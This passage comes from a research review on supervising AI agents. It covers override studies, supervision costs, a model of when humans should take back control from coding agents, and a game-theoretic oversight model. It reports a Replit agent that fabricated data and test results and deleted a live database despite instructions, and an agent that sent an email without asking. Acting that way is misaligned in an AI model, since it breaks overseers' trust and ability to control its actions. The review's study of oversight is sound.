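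The two analyses' results differ on robots, since Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms. Both compare AI mainly with other people, often experts. A supervisor deciding whether to delegate usually compares the agent with herself, and the experiments by Dietvorst and Logg suggest that people are less inclined to choose a machine over themselves than over someone else.

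### What reliably raises delegation

Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's output has the most consistent experimental support as a way to increase its use. It raised use by 21 to 44 percentage points in three experiments, though the same researchers ran all three and used only two forecasting tasks. People also delegate more when they believe the machine is more accurate, a pattern found in nearly all of this work, including the pasteurisation plant research and the meta-analyses.

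The effect of showing people a track record depends on what they expected. In Reich's experiment, a record of 80% nearly doubled the share who chose the algorithm. In Dietvorst's 2015 studies, seeing the model's results made people less willing to use it. This may be partly because Reich's participants read one reassuring figure, while Dietvorst's watched the errors happen one by one. The airline participants had also expected the model to be right five times as often as it was. A record should raise delegation when people underestimate an agent and lower it when they overestimate it. That makes it more useful than a flattering name, which raises delegation whether or not the agent is good.

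### Agents that act

Nearly all of these experiments concern algorithms that forecast, advise or supply an answer. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, "delegation" meant letting a scripted answer stand, and the AI took no action with further consequences. Participants also learned the correct answer every time, which people who supervise agents often don't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, found that users overlooked errors in an agent's log.

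Trust in an agent depends on the errors people notice. Suppose one agent fails on 4% of tasks and reports every failure, while another fails on 5% and its supervisor notices only 60% of the failures. The second agent will seem to fail on 3% of tasks, so it will earn more trust than the first, although it is less reliable. If people punish visible mistakes severely, they may favour agents whose mistakes are hard to see.

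In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, considering AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make decisions with some autonomy. They found that people's acceptance depended on the AI's capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seemed. But acceptance is a weaker commitment than delegation, because someone can welcome an agent and still want to approve everything it does.

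The most direct evidence so far on agents that take actions is the small OpenClaw experiment, in which students trusted the agent least after it had sent an email without asking. Forecasting experiments can't capture this reaction because the model in them never acts. A supervisor may reasonably believe that an agent writes excellent emails but not trust it to decide when to send them. A higher success rate would do little to reduce this distrust, but requiring the agent to stop at a draft might remove it.

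## What happens when people override good decisions

An override changes a decision that an agent has proposed or made. It improves the result when the supervisor has spotted an error or knows something the agent doesn't, and worsens the result when the agent was right. The effect of overrides therefore depends on how well people choose which decisions to change.

The cost test shows how selective they have to be. Leave out the supervisor's time, and suppose that accepting a wrong decision costs as much as rejecting a right one. If overriding an error always fixes it, her overrides improve the results on average only if

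d/f > (1 − p)/p

where d and f are now her chances of overriding a wrong and a right decision, and p is still the agent's error rate. If the agent is wrong 27% of the time, she must be more than 2.7 times as likely to override its errors as its correct decisions. At an error rate of 5% the ratio must exceed 19, and at 2% it must exceed 49. A supervisor whose overrides helped last year can do harm this year with no change in her own judgment, simply because the agent has improved.

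### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained with help from the same AI model in three different roles. They traded coloured chips in groups of three over nine turns. Each player knew only what the chips were worth to them, and a good trade could leave both sides better off. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. Players' bonuses depended on their surplus, the value that trading had added to their chips.

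Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. As an advisor, the model suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it. Players could also decline help on any turn, and did so for roughly half of their proposals.

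Zhu and colleagues measured each group's surplus as a share of the largest total possible in its game. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier experiment. The table shows how access to each kind of help changed that share, and the average joint surplus an accepted trade created for its two parties.

| Help available | Players who preferred it | Change in group surplus | Surplus per trade, AI-assisted offers | Surplus per trade, players' own offers |
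|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 3.29 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Players preferred the advisor to the delegate by more than two to one, although only the delegate seemed to raise their group's surplus noticeably.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". Players changed the advisor's proposals 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than bigger. Only about 30% changed their offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. On this account, people moved good proposals towards small, even swaps, such as one chip for one, and the delegate did better because nobody could interfere with it.

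### Problems with the human filter

The benefit of the delegate is uncertain. Its group effect has a p-value of 0.033, but Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the baseline, which made a chance result more likely. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to have AI or not.

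The estimated gain of 0.084 also looks large. Adding it to the baseline gives 0.621, but the agents scored only 0.595 in simulations where they played all three seats. Players with access to the delegate still made just over half of the proposals themselves, so they would have had to do better with part-time help than the agents did alone. That is possible, but luck probably accounts for some of the gain.

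The time limit also put players at a disadvantage when they had to review the model's response. They had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took about 10.5 seconds to respond. Players using the advisor or the coach had to read the response and finish their offer in the remaining time, whereas the delegate acted directly. A supervisor with ten minutes to consider a plan might edit it much better.

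The figures on surplus per trade don't fit the proposed mechanism well either. AI-assisted trades were almost as good in advisor games as in delegate games (3.20 against 3.29) and almost as numerous (158 against 160), but they should have been much worse if players' edits had caused most of the loss. The larger gap was in the offers players made on their own. If those had been as good in advisor games as in delegate games, more than four-fifths of the difference in surplus per trade would have disappeared.

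Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the whole market, including the offers of people who weren't using the delegate. But they concede that the advisor's offers were about as good and had no such effect. Skilled bargainers may instead have played by hand more often when the only alternative was to let the delegate make the move. In that case, the delegate changed who was making offers by hand without improving anyone's own offers.

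The experiment provides some evidence that people pass up good proposals. In advisor games, trades that began with the AI's help created clearly more surplus than trades that players devised alone, yet players did not use the advisor for 45% of their proposals. The evidence that taking away the right to edit improves results is weaker. Players used the advisor somewhat more often than the delegate, which is consistent with the earlier finding that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output.

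Their preference for the advisor was also fairly reasonable. It may partly reflect a control premium, but the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played, and someone who doesn't know whether an agent is good should want to see its proposals first. Outside a nine-turn game with strangers, an even swap can also build goodwill worth more than the surplus it gives up.

### Overrides in hiring, bail and pricing

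Field studies avoid some of these problems because the participants are familiar with the work, and the results matter. Most of the systems studied are simpler than an AI agent, but they also propose or make decisions that a person can overrule.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while one with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the maximum number of exceptions possible with the same applicants.

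Keeping workers was the firms' main difficulty, since the median worker left after 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays about 6 to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. Among the subset of workers whose hourly output the firms recorded, there was no sign that the exceptions had led to higher productivity.

Managers chose when to make exceptions, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant had turned a manager down, the yellow one she hired would wrongly count as an exception. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely. They also followed applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over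 greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. The evidence against hiring reds is therefore stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows.

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate, because no one can see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where judges saw an algorithm's risk scores before deciding whom to release. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge faced a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore use the records of lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. They then compared each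 judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not look less accurate merely for being more lenient than it.

On average, judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by overriding it at random.

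The online fashion retailer Zalando assigned overrides at random, which neither of the earlier studies did. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a bigger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked some of these changes without telling the managers who proposed them. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Zalando.

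The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' changes with the lowest forecast profit margins. Blocking these changes raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. That percentage is probably so large because these products were earning very little to begin with.

The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered all products in eight countries. Where managers had intervened, blocking their changes reduced revenue by 38% and made no clear difference to profit overall. Blocking the changes ranked in the better half reduced profit, so those overrides had been worth making. Blocking those in the worse half appeared to raise profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the increase could have been chance. Two weeks is also a short trial for fashion. Stock left unsold at a higher price may need a much larger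 discount at the end of the season, so the managers' discounts might look better over a longer period.

These studies support the claim that many overrides of a good system do harm, but they don't support banning overrides. At Zalando, a complete ban would have gained nothing measurable, while blocking only the changes with poor forecasts looked profitable. Banning the bail judges' overrides would have improved the average result but lost the best judges' contribution.

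### What people know that the system doesn't

The best reason to override a system is that a person has relevant information the system lacks. Huelden and colleagues describe fashion managers who notice a change in taste before it appears in the sales data. But the same managers set one discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one in each. An override can therefore add useful knowledge about a trend and still lose money by ignoring differences between markets. It would then be better to give the algorithm the information about the trend and let it calculate the prices.

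Extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. All the bail judges could see information that the algorithm ignored. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to lie in how they used that information. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted more strongly to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. A supervisor who tightens control over all of an agent's work after one alarming failure may be making the same mistake.

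People seem to improve decisions most when the system has little information. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' overrides improved demand forecasts when historical data was scarce or uncertainty was high, but made them worse when managers were responding to pressure from others in the business. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis that includes a field experiment, reports a similar pattern in sales. A model of the salesperson's own past pricing usually earned more than the salesperson, but human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

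Some overrides reveal a fault in the instructions. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it, and workers departed from this for 5.8% of packages. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish cases where the worker knew a better solution from cases where the prescribed packing was too difficult or troublesome to carry out. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

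Rather than forbid the switches, the researchers built a new algorithm that predicted when a worker was likely to choose a larger box and adjusted its instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, workers switched boxes for 23.8% of the packages it targeted, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and packed them 4.5% faster. The trial compared two algorithms, so it doesn't show what would have happened if workers had obeyed the old one. But it suggests treating repeated overrides of the same kind as information about the system. If a developer keeps rewriting an agent's database queries because they are hard to read, a clearer instruction to the agent could avoid both the rewriting and the argument about whose version is better.

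A system can also make errors that any person would notice and could correct without special expertise. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions an automatically priced textbook that reached $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers as much as £100,000. Such errors may hardly affect a system's average performance, because they are rare, but correcting them can account for most of the money that supervision saves. Studies that measure average accuracy can miss this benefit.

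### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference expressed in standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

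When people outperformed the AI, combining the two worked better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervisor does at an approval prompt.

In each of two tasks from a single study, the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its verdicts. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 errors in every 1,000 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

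The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose between fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Explaining the AI's answers or stating its confidence made no reliable difference, despite the considerable work researchers had put into both.

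There were already signs that these results might not last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) reported much the same pattern for generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of studies. AI agents did nearly all the searching for papers and extracting of numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

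The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. It may also slightly understate how well people and AI perform together, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results. A lucky score by either the person or the AI therefore raises the standard that the combination has to meet. A supervisor has to choose how to work without that hindsight.

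Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person review all of it. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Still, it fits the bird and hotel results. Suppose a supervisor decides what an invoice should say and leaves the date formatting to the agent. Her judgment is probably better than the agent's on the content, but if she reviews the formatting too, she may make it worse.

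### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

An override is most likely to help when the supervisor can name a relevant fact that the agent lacked, or when the case is unlike those the agent has handled well before. A customer's request by phone to delay an invoice is a good reason to stop an agent from sending it, but a preference for different wording usually isn't. But an expert can sense that something is wrong before she can explain it. She could then ask the agent to check the point, which often takes less work than replacing its decision.

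The more a harmful command would cost, the less accurate her rejections need to be. In the invoice example, a harmful command costs $200, ten times the $20 wasted by rejecting a good one. With an error rate of 2%, she breaks even if she is 4.9 times as likely to reject a bad command as a good one, instead of the 49 times she would need if both mistakes cost the same. On the live database, where a mistake might cost $50,000, she could reject every command and still come out ahead.

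Counting overrides won't show whether they help. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average, but the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. A supervisor needs to record the agent's original decision, her replacement and her reason, then check which decision was better. She can often do this for code by running the same tests on both versions. For other work, she may never see what the agent's choice would have led to, just as a judge never sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

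Zalando solved this problem by letting the algorithm's decision stand in randomly selected cases. A team could do the same with an agent's low-stakes, reversible decisions. A supervisor would record that she wanted to override a decision, and a random draw would determine whether the override took effect. Comparing the two groups would show how much her overrides improved or worsened results, including any that replaced one acceptable answer with another.

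It takes a fair number of cases to show that a supervisor's overrides help. Suppose that 70% of her overrides improve on the agent's decisions and the rest make things worse. With 20 overrides on record, she has only about a 42% chance of showing convincingly that she does better than a coin toss. With 50, the chance is about 86%. If she overrides 7% of the agent's decisions, it will take roughly 700 decisions to collect 50 overrides. A team can collect enough sooner by pooling its records, but it should keep different kinds of work separate, because a supervisor may improve an agent's decisions about new customers and worsen its decisions about old ones.

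## The cost of supervision and when to take control back

In the cost test, the cost of a check is the supervisor's time plus any delay. Both are harder to see when one person supervises several agents, because she spends time switching between them, and some may wait while she deals with another. Oversight overhead is the human time, delay and lost output that result from overseeing a task. A team can measure it as minutes of attention per task, hours between an agent finishing its work and a person approving it, or finished tasks per hour. Robotics researchers developed similar measures more than 20 years ago to work out how many robots one person could control.

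### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A robot usually does worse the longer its user ignores it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built their measures on this. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. One robot therefore takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once, is the inverse of that share:

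fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

A car has almost no neglect time, so one person cannot drive two at once. A factory robot that runs for 60 days after one day of setup has a fan-out of 61.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down. Detailed instructions can also lengthen it, but they take time to write. If a developer spends 40 minutes on a specification that lets an agent run for an hour, the fan-out is 2.5. With 5 minutes of attention for every 10 minutes of the agent's work, the fan-out would be 3.

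In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts: checking on all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. They also tried to measure neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing how long each ran before it got stuck. The results consistently overestimated how long people left robots alone. Users stepped in early, sometimes because they saw a dead end ahead or because they didn't trust the robot to sort out small problems.

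Distrust can therefore reduce fan-out even when the machine is capable. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes the robot's capability with the person's behaviour. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than the earlier ones. A team using a coding agent could record how long the agent can work acceptably alone and how long its supervisor actually leaves it alone. If the second time is much shorter, that would suggest over-control, although some early interventions are worthwhile, such as steering a robot away from a dead end.

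### One developer and several coding agents

Suppose a coding agent works on a small bug for 10 minutes, and a developer then takes 5 minutes to check the result and assign the next bug. Her fan-out is 10/5 + 1 = 3. Each agent finishes a task every 15 minutes, so three agents finish 12 an hour, which is the most she can check at 5 minutes each.

If the agents become five times faster, the neglect time falls to 2 minutes and the fan-out to 2/5 + 1 = 1.4. Output stays at 12 an hour, because checking already took up all her time. Halving the checking time to 2.5 minutes, with the original agents, would let her supervise five agents and finish 24 tasks an hour.

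Extra checks are expensive when the supervisor's time limits output. Suppose she also pauses each agent halfway through its task and looks at its work for a minute. Each task now takes 6 minutes of her time, so output falls from 12 tasks an hour to 10. If a finished task is worth $30, the extra checks cost $60 an hour, or $6 per task. At the pay rate in the invoice example, a minute of her time costs only $1.50, so a supervisor who counts only wages can greatly underestimate the cost of a check.

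These figures are for tasks that all take the same time. In practice, two agents may need her at once, and at other times none will. The table shows the results when working and checking times vary randomly around the same averages of 10 and 5 minutes. The last column adds half a minute to every interaction for each agent beyond the third, to allow for the effort of keeping track of them.

| Agents | Tasks per hour | Average wait for the developer | Tasks per hour if extra agents slow her down |
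|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 4 minutes | 9.5 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 7 minutes | 10.1 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 11 minutes | 9.8 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 15 minutes | 9.2 |

A fourth agent is worthwhile in both cases, even though it exceeds the fan-out of 3, because an idle coding agent costs little and an idle developer costs a lot. But if keeping track of more agents slows her down, adding a fifth reduces output. Olsen and Wood describe the same pattern with robots: performance rises with each added robot until the user's attention runs out, then levels off, and may fall if the extra robots still take up attention.

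### Queues for review

Similar delays arise when a team's pull requests all go to one reviewer. Suppose she can handle 4 an hour, and both the arrivals and the review times vary randomly. By a standard result of queueing theory, the average time from submission to the end of the review, in hours, is

1/(4 − arrivals per hour)

With 3 arrivals an hour, a pull request takes 1 hour on average, including the wait. With 20% more arrivals, or 3.6 an hour, it takes 2.5 hours, although she still spends an average of only 15 minutes on each. With 4 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows indefinitely.

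An unnecessary review also delays the work behind it. At 3.6 arrivals an hour, each additional pull request adds about 25 hours to the total time that pull requests spend in the system, of which 2.5 hours are its own time and the rest is delay to others. At 3 arrivals an hour, it adds 4 hours, including 1 of its own. The delay a review causes therefore depends on how busy the reviewer is, and a review that passes the cost test on a quiet morning may fail it on a busy afternoon. If the team exempted the least risky sixth of its pull requests from review, arrivals would drop from 3.6 to 3 an hour, and the rest would take 1 hour each instead of 2.5.

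A team can shorten the queue without skipping any reviews. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average time at 3.6 arrivals an hour would fall from 2.5 hours to about 1.4. That is a good reason to keep an agent's changes similar in size. If review times still varied but two reviewers, each as busy as the single reviewer, shared one queue, the average would be about 1.3 hours.

### One operator and four drones

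Fan-out can look too high if nobody counts the time machines spend waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this waiting time in a simulated military mission and added it to the formula as WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

WT covers the time a vehicle waits for attention because the operator is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed the problem. If each coding agent waited 5 minutes per task, the developer's fan-out would fall from 3 to 10/(5 + 5) + 1 = 2. The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, which makes sense for aircraft over enemy territory. The difference matters more for coding agents, because a developer working through a queue is still producing results, but the time is lost if she hasn't noticed that an agent has stopped.

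In the experiment, 12 people, most of them officers or military trainees, each supervised four drones that attacked air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most groups, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

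Cummings and Mitchell varied how much the computer did, with three people at each level. The first group saw the schedule as a text table, and the second saw it as a coloured timeline. The third also received suggestions for avoiding busy periods. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, which is about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

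The two groups with the most automation dealt with each drone faster. But most of the waiting came from problems that operators overlooked, which accounted for 63% of it in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area. Delays averaged 264 seconds when an operator overlooked a problem, compared with 82 seconds when an operator was handling one and 35 seconds when a drone was queued for attention.

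In the harder session, adding the measured waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% for the group with automatic firing and by as much as 67% for the other groups. Operators who received suggestions became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected other problems, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they could not effectively control four drones. Automation that acted unless the operator vetoed it seems to have required less attention than automation that gave advice, though groups of three people are too small to establish this.

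These results suggest that a coding team should first measure how long its agents wait before anyone notices. If a developer takes 15 minutes to see an agent's question and 2 minutes to answer it, a clear notification will save more time than a faster answer. Heavy workloads can also make checks less reliable. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A reviewer who can handle 4 pull requests an hour and receives 3.6 is busy 90% of the time.

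### When one error leads to another

Neglect time can vary. An agent that has just made a mistake may need attention sooner than one that has been working well. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who decides when to take over from an agent, how carefully to check its work, and when to hand control back.

Yan and colleagues begin with a recorded session in which a coding agent worked on Microsoft's Azure software for Java. The agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. About three minutes later, it reported that a piece of set-up code was missing, but it had already inspected a file that contained the code. They call the first mistake an action error and the second a state error, which is a false belief or claim about the project. A false claim can stay in the agent's working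 context, where the agent may treat it as fact and make further mistakes.

They represent this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In simplified notation, the rate of errors of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e)

Here μᵢ is the rate of such errors when there have been no earlier ones. The sum covers all past errors, each with time s and type j. The function φ gives how much each one still raises the risk. This effect shrinks as time passes and as the supervisor puts more effort, e, into checking.

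In the paper's simulations, a project lasts 8 units of time, and an agent with no past errors makes 0.60 errors per unit. Immediately after an error, the rate rises to 1.10 if nobody checks the work, but only to 0.65 if a supervisor checks with 90% of the maximum effort. Without checks, the rate falls back to about 0.70 one unit later if there are no more errors. If nobody checks and the process runs long enough, each error directly causes an average of 0.5 more errors. Those errors cause others, so the total is twice what it would be if errors didn't lead to more errors.

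Clustering changes the cost test. Suppose each uncaught $200 mistake by the invoice agent leads on average to one more like it, and catching the first prevents the second. Then L is $400, and reading the command, which costs about $3.20, prevents $5.60 of expected loss instead of $2.80. Clustering justifies closer checks for a while in the session where the error occurred, but not tighter control of the agent's unrelated work, where the false belief isn't present.

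### The costs of checking and switching

The model has two regimes. In the first, a person directs the work with help from the AI and chooses how much to check. Errors can still happen, because the AI's suggestions are part of the work. In the second, the AI works alone with only a minimal automatic safeguard. The supervisor tries to maximise

final quality + progress − operating and checking costs − risk penalty − switching costs

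In the simulations, the human-led regime costs at least 3.25 points per unit of time and the autonomous regime at least 1.5. Checking with full effort adds another 1.25. Every change of regime adds 0.20, and the supervisor's readiness to switch quickly also adds to the cost.

The supervisor doesn't choose the exact moment of a switch but sets a rate, which determines how soon it is likely to happen. For a supervisor with full information, the best rate is

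(gain from switching − 0.20)/0.30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. If switching would gain less than 0.20 points, she should leave things as they are. If it would gain 0.50, the best rate is 1, so the switch takes one unit of time on average. Even at the maximum rate, it takes a quarter of a unit. This suits gradual changes in supervision but not emergencies, and Yan and colleagues say that a critical error may require an immediate override, which the model doesn't include.

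The risk penalty strongly affects the results. With the values in the simulations, an average state error subtracts about 2.1 points through this penalty and at most 0.5 through lost quality. A supervisor who cared only about average results, as in the cost test, would have much less reason to take control than the simulated one.

### Evidence from agents' logs

Yan and colleagues examined 163 coding-agent sessions from five GitHub projects to find out whether real errors cluster. They identified 50 action errors and 111 state errors. They then fitted two models to 85 of the sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. One model used only background information, such as the project and the time since the session began. The other also used the times and types of earlier errors.

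The model with a memory of past errors predicted the timing of new ones better, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). This is equivalent to assigning the observed timing about 21% more probability per error. A memory of past failures also improved predictions in a second dataset, which had 950 agent runs on multi-step tasks and 270 failed decisions.

The evidence that errors cluster is fairly weak. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the same kind of model had an advantage small enough to be due to chance. The researchers call both analyses exploratory and the error labels in the GitHub sessions provisional.

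Errors may also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. An early mistake would then be a good reason to watch the rest of the session, but correcting it wouldn't prevent later ones. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using only logs, and experiments have given mixed results. In one that Yan and colleagues cite, inserting false steps into a model's context made its later steps less accurate, except in models that reasoned before answering. Many current coding agents use models of that kind, so an early error may cause fewer later ones than the simulations assume.

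### Simulated handovers

Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a policy for switching between the regimes. They compared it with never switching, and with a policy that was given the number of past errors but not their timing. The table gives average scores over 4,096 simulated projects for each starting regime. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the human in control |
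|---|---|---|
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Switch, without the timing of errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switch, with the timing of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximately optimal, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The policy that received the timing of errors did best of the trained policies and came close to the full-information benchmark. It typically became more likely to take control after errors, then checked less and became more likely to hand control back as time passed without new ones. But switching control doesn't always help. When the human started in control, the policy without the timing of errors did worse than a human who never delegated. Of the eight policies the researchers trained using several learning methods, only one beat that human.

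The best amount of human control also depended heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows the share of the project the human controlled after the policy was retrained for each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Starting with the AI | Starting with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 46% | 58% |
| Errors half as contagious | 1% | 5% |
| Errors 1.5 times as contagious | 74% | 98% |
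| Basic cost of human control 25% lower | 76% | nearly 100% |
| Basic cost of human control 25% higher | 14% | 19% |
| Fee for each switch doubled | 43% | 82% |

A supervisor who thinks errors are twice as contagious as they are could therefore spend about half her time in control when she should almost never take over. Underestimating contagion is just as serious. The right amount of control also changes sharply with the cost of human time. When that cost was higher, the policy that started with the AI allowed 6.2 errors per project, compared with 5.1 at the lower cost, because preventing the extra error was no longer worth the human time.

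When the switching fee doubled, a human who started in control kept it for longer, while one who started without it had control for slightly less time. Default settings may therefore matter most where handing over work takes effort, for example because a developer has to read an hour of the agent's work before she can continue it herself.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

The model's most serious limitation is its assumption that the supervisor learns of every error immediately, even while the AI works alone. A supervisor can't respond to a cluster of errors she hasn't seen, and in the drone experiment, failing to notice problems caused most of the waiting.

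Some errors are much easier to detect than others. If an agent tries to open a file in the wrong place, the failure appears in the log. But someone has to compare a false claim about the project with the evidence to recognise it. More than two-thirds of the errors in the GitHub sessions were false claims. Yan and colleagues labelled them afterwards, sometimes using evidence that might not have been available at the time.

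Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection would let errors accumulate and might make sustained supervision more valuable. Autonomous work would also take more human effort than the model assumes, because someone would have to look for errors while the AI was in control. Automated tests could find some of these errors with little effort, and occasional checks at random times could reveal errors that the tests miss.

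The benefits of checking are also an assumption. In the simulations, checking prevents a fixed proportion of the errors that follow from earlier ones, but it doesn't prevent the first error or make any error less severe. Nobody has measured these effects for human supervisors of coding agents. The model has only one supervisor and one agent. If the supervisor had three agents, taking over from one would leave the other two waiting, so the downside of taking control would depend on the queue.

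Even a good rule for taking control can't replace a sandbox. Yan and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had earlier fabricated data and test results. A supervisor would have had good reason to take over at that point, but only if they were watching and noticed the fabrications.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

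If an agent can recognise risky steps, its supervisor doesn't have to watch for them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this arrangement as a game between an agent and a human. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

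The local alignment theorem gives conditions under which an agent can switch from asking to acting in one situation without making the human worse off, as long as the switch doesn't make the agent worse off by its own measure.

The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes their own policy, the value they expect to receive changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's value can also contain a separate part, U, which depends on the agent's policy but not on the human's. When the agent stops asking in one situation,

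change in the agent's value = change in Φ

change in the human's value = change in Φ + change in U

The second condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that U doesn't fall when the agent asks less. If the agent is no worse off, Φ hasn't fallen either, so the human's value can't have fallen.

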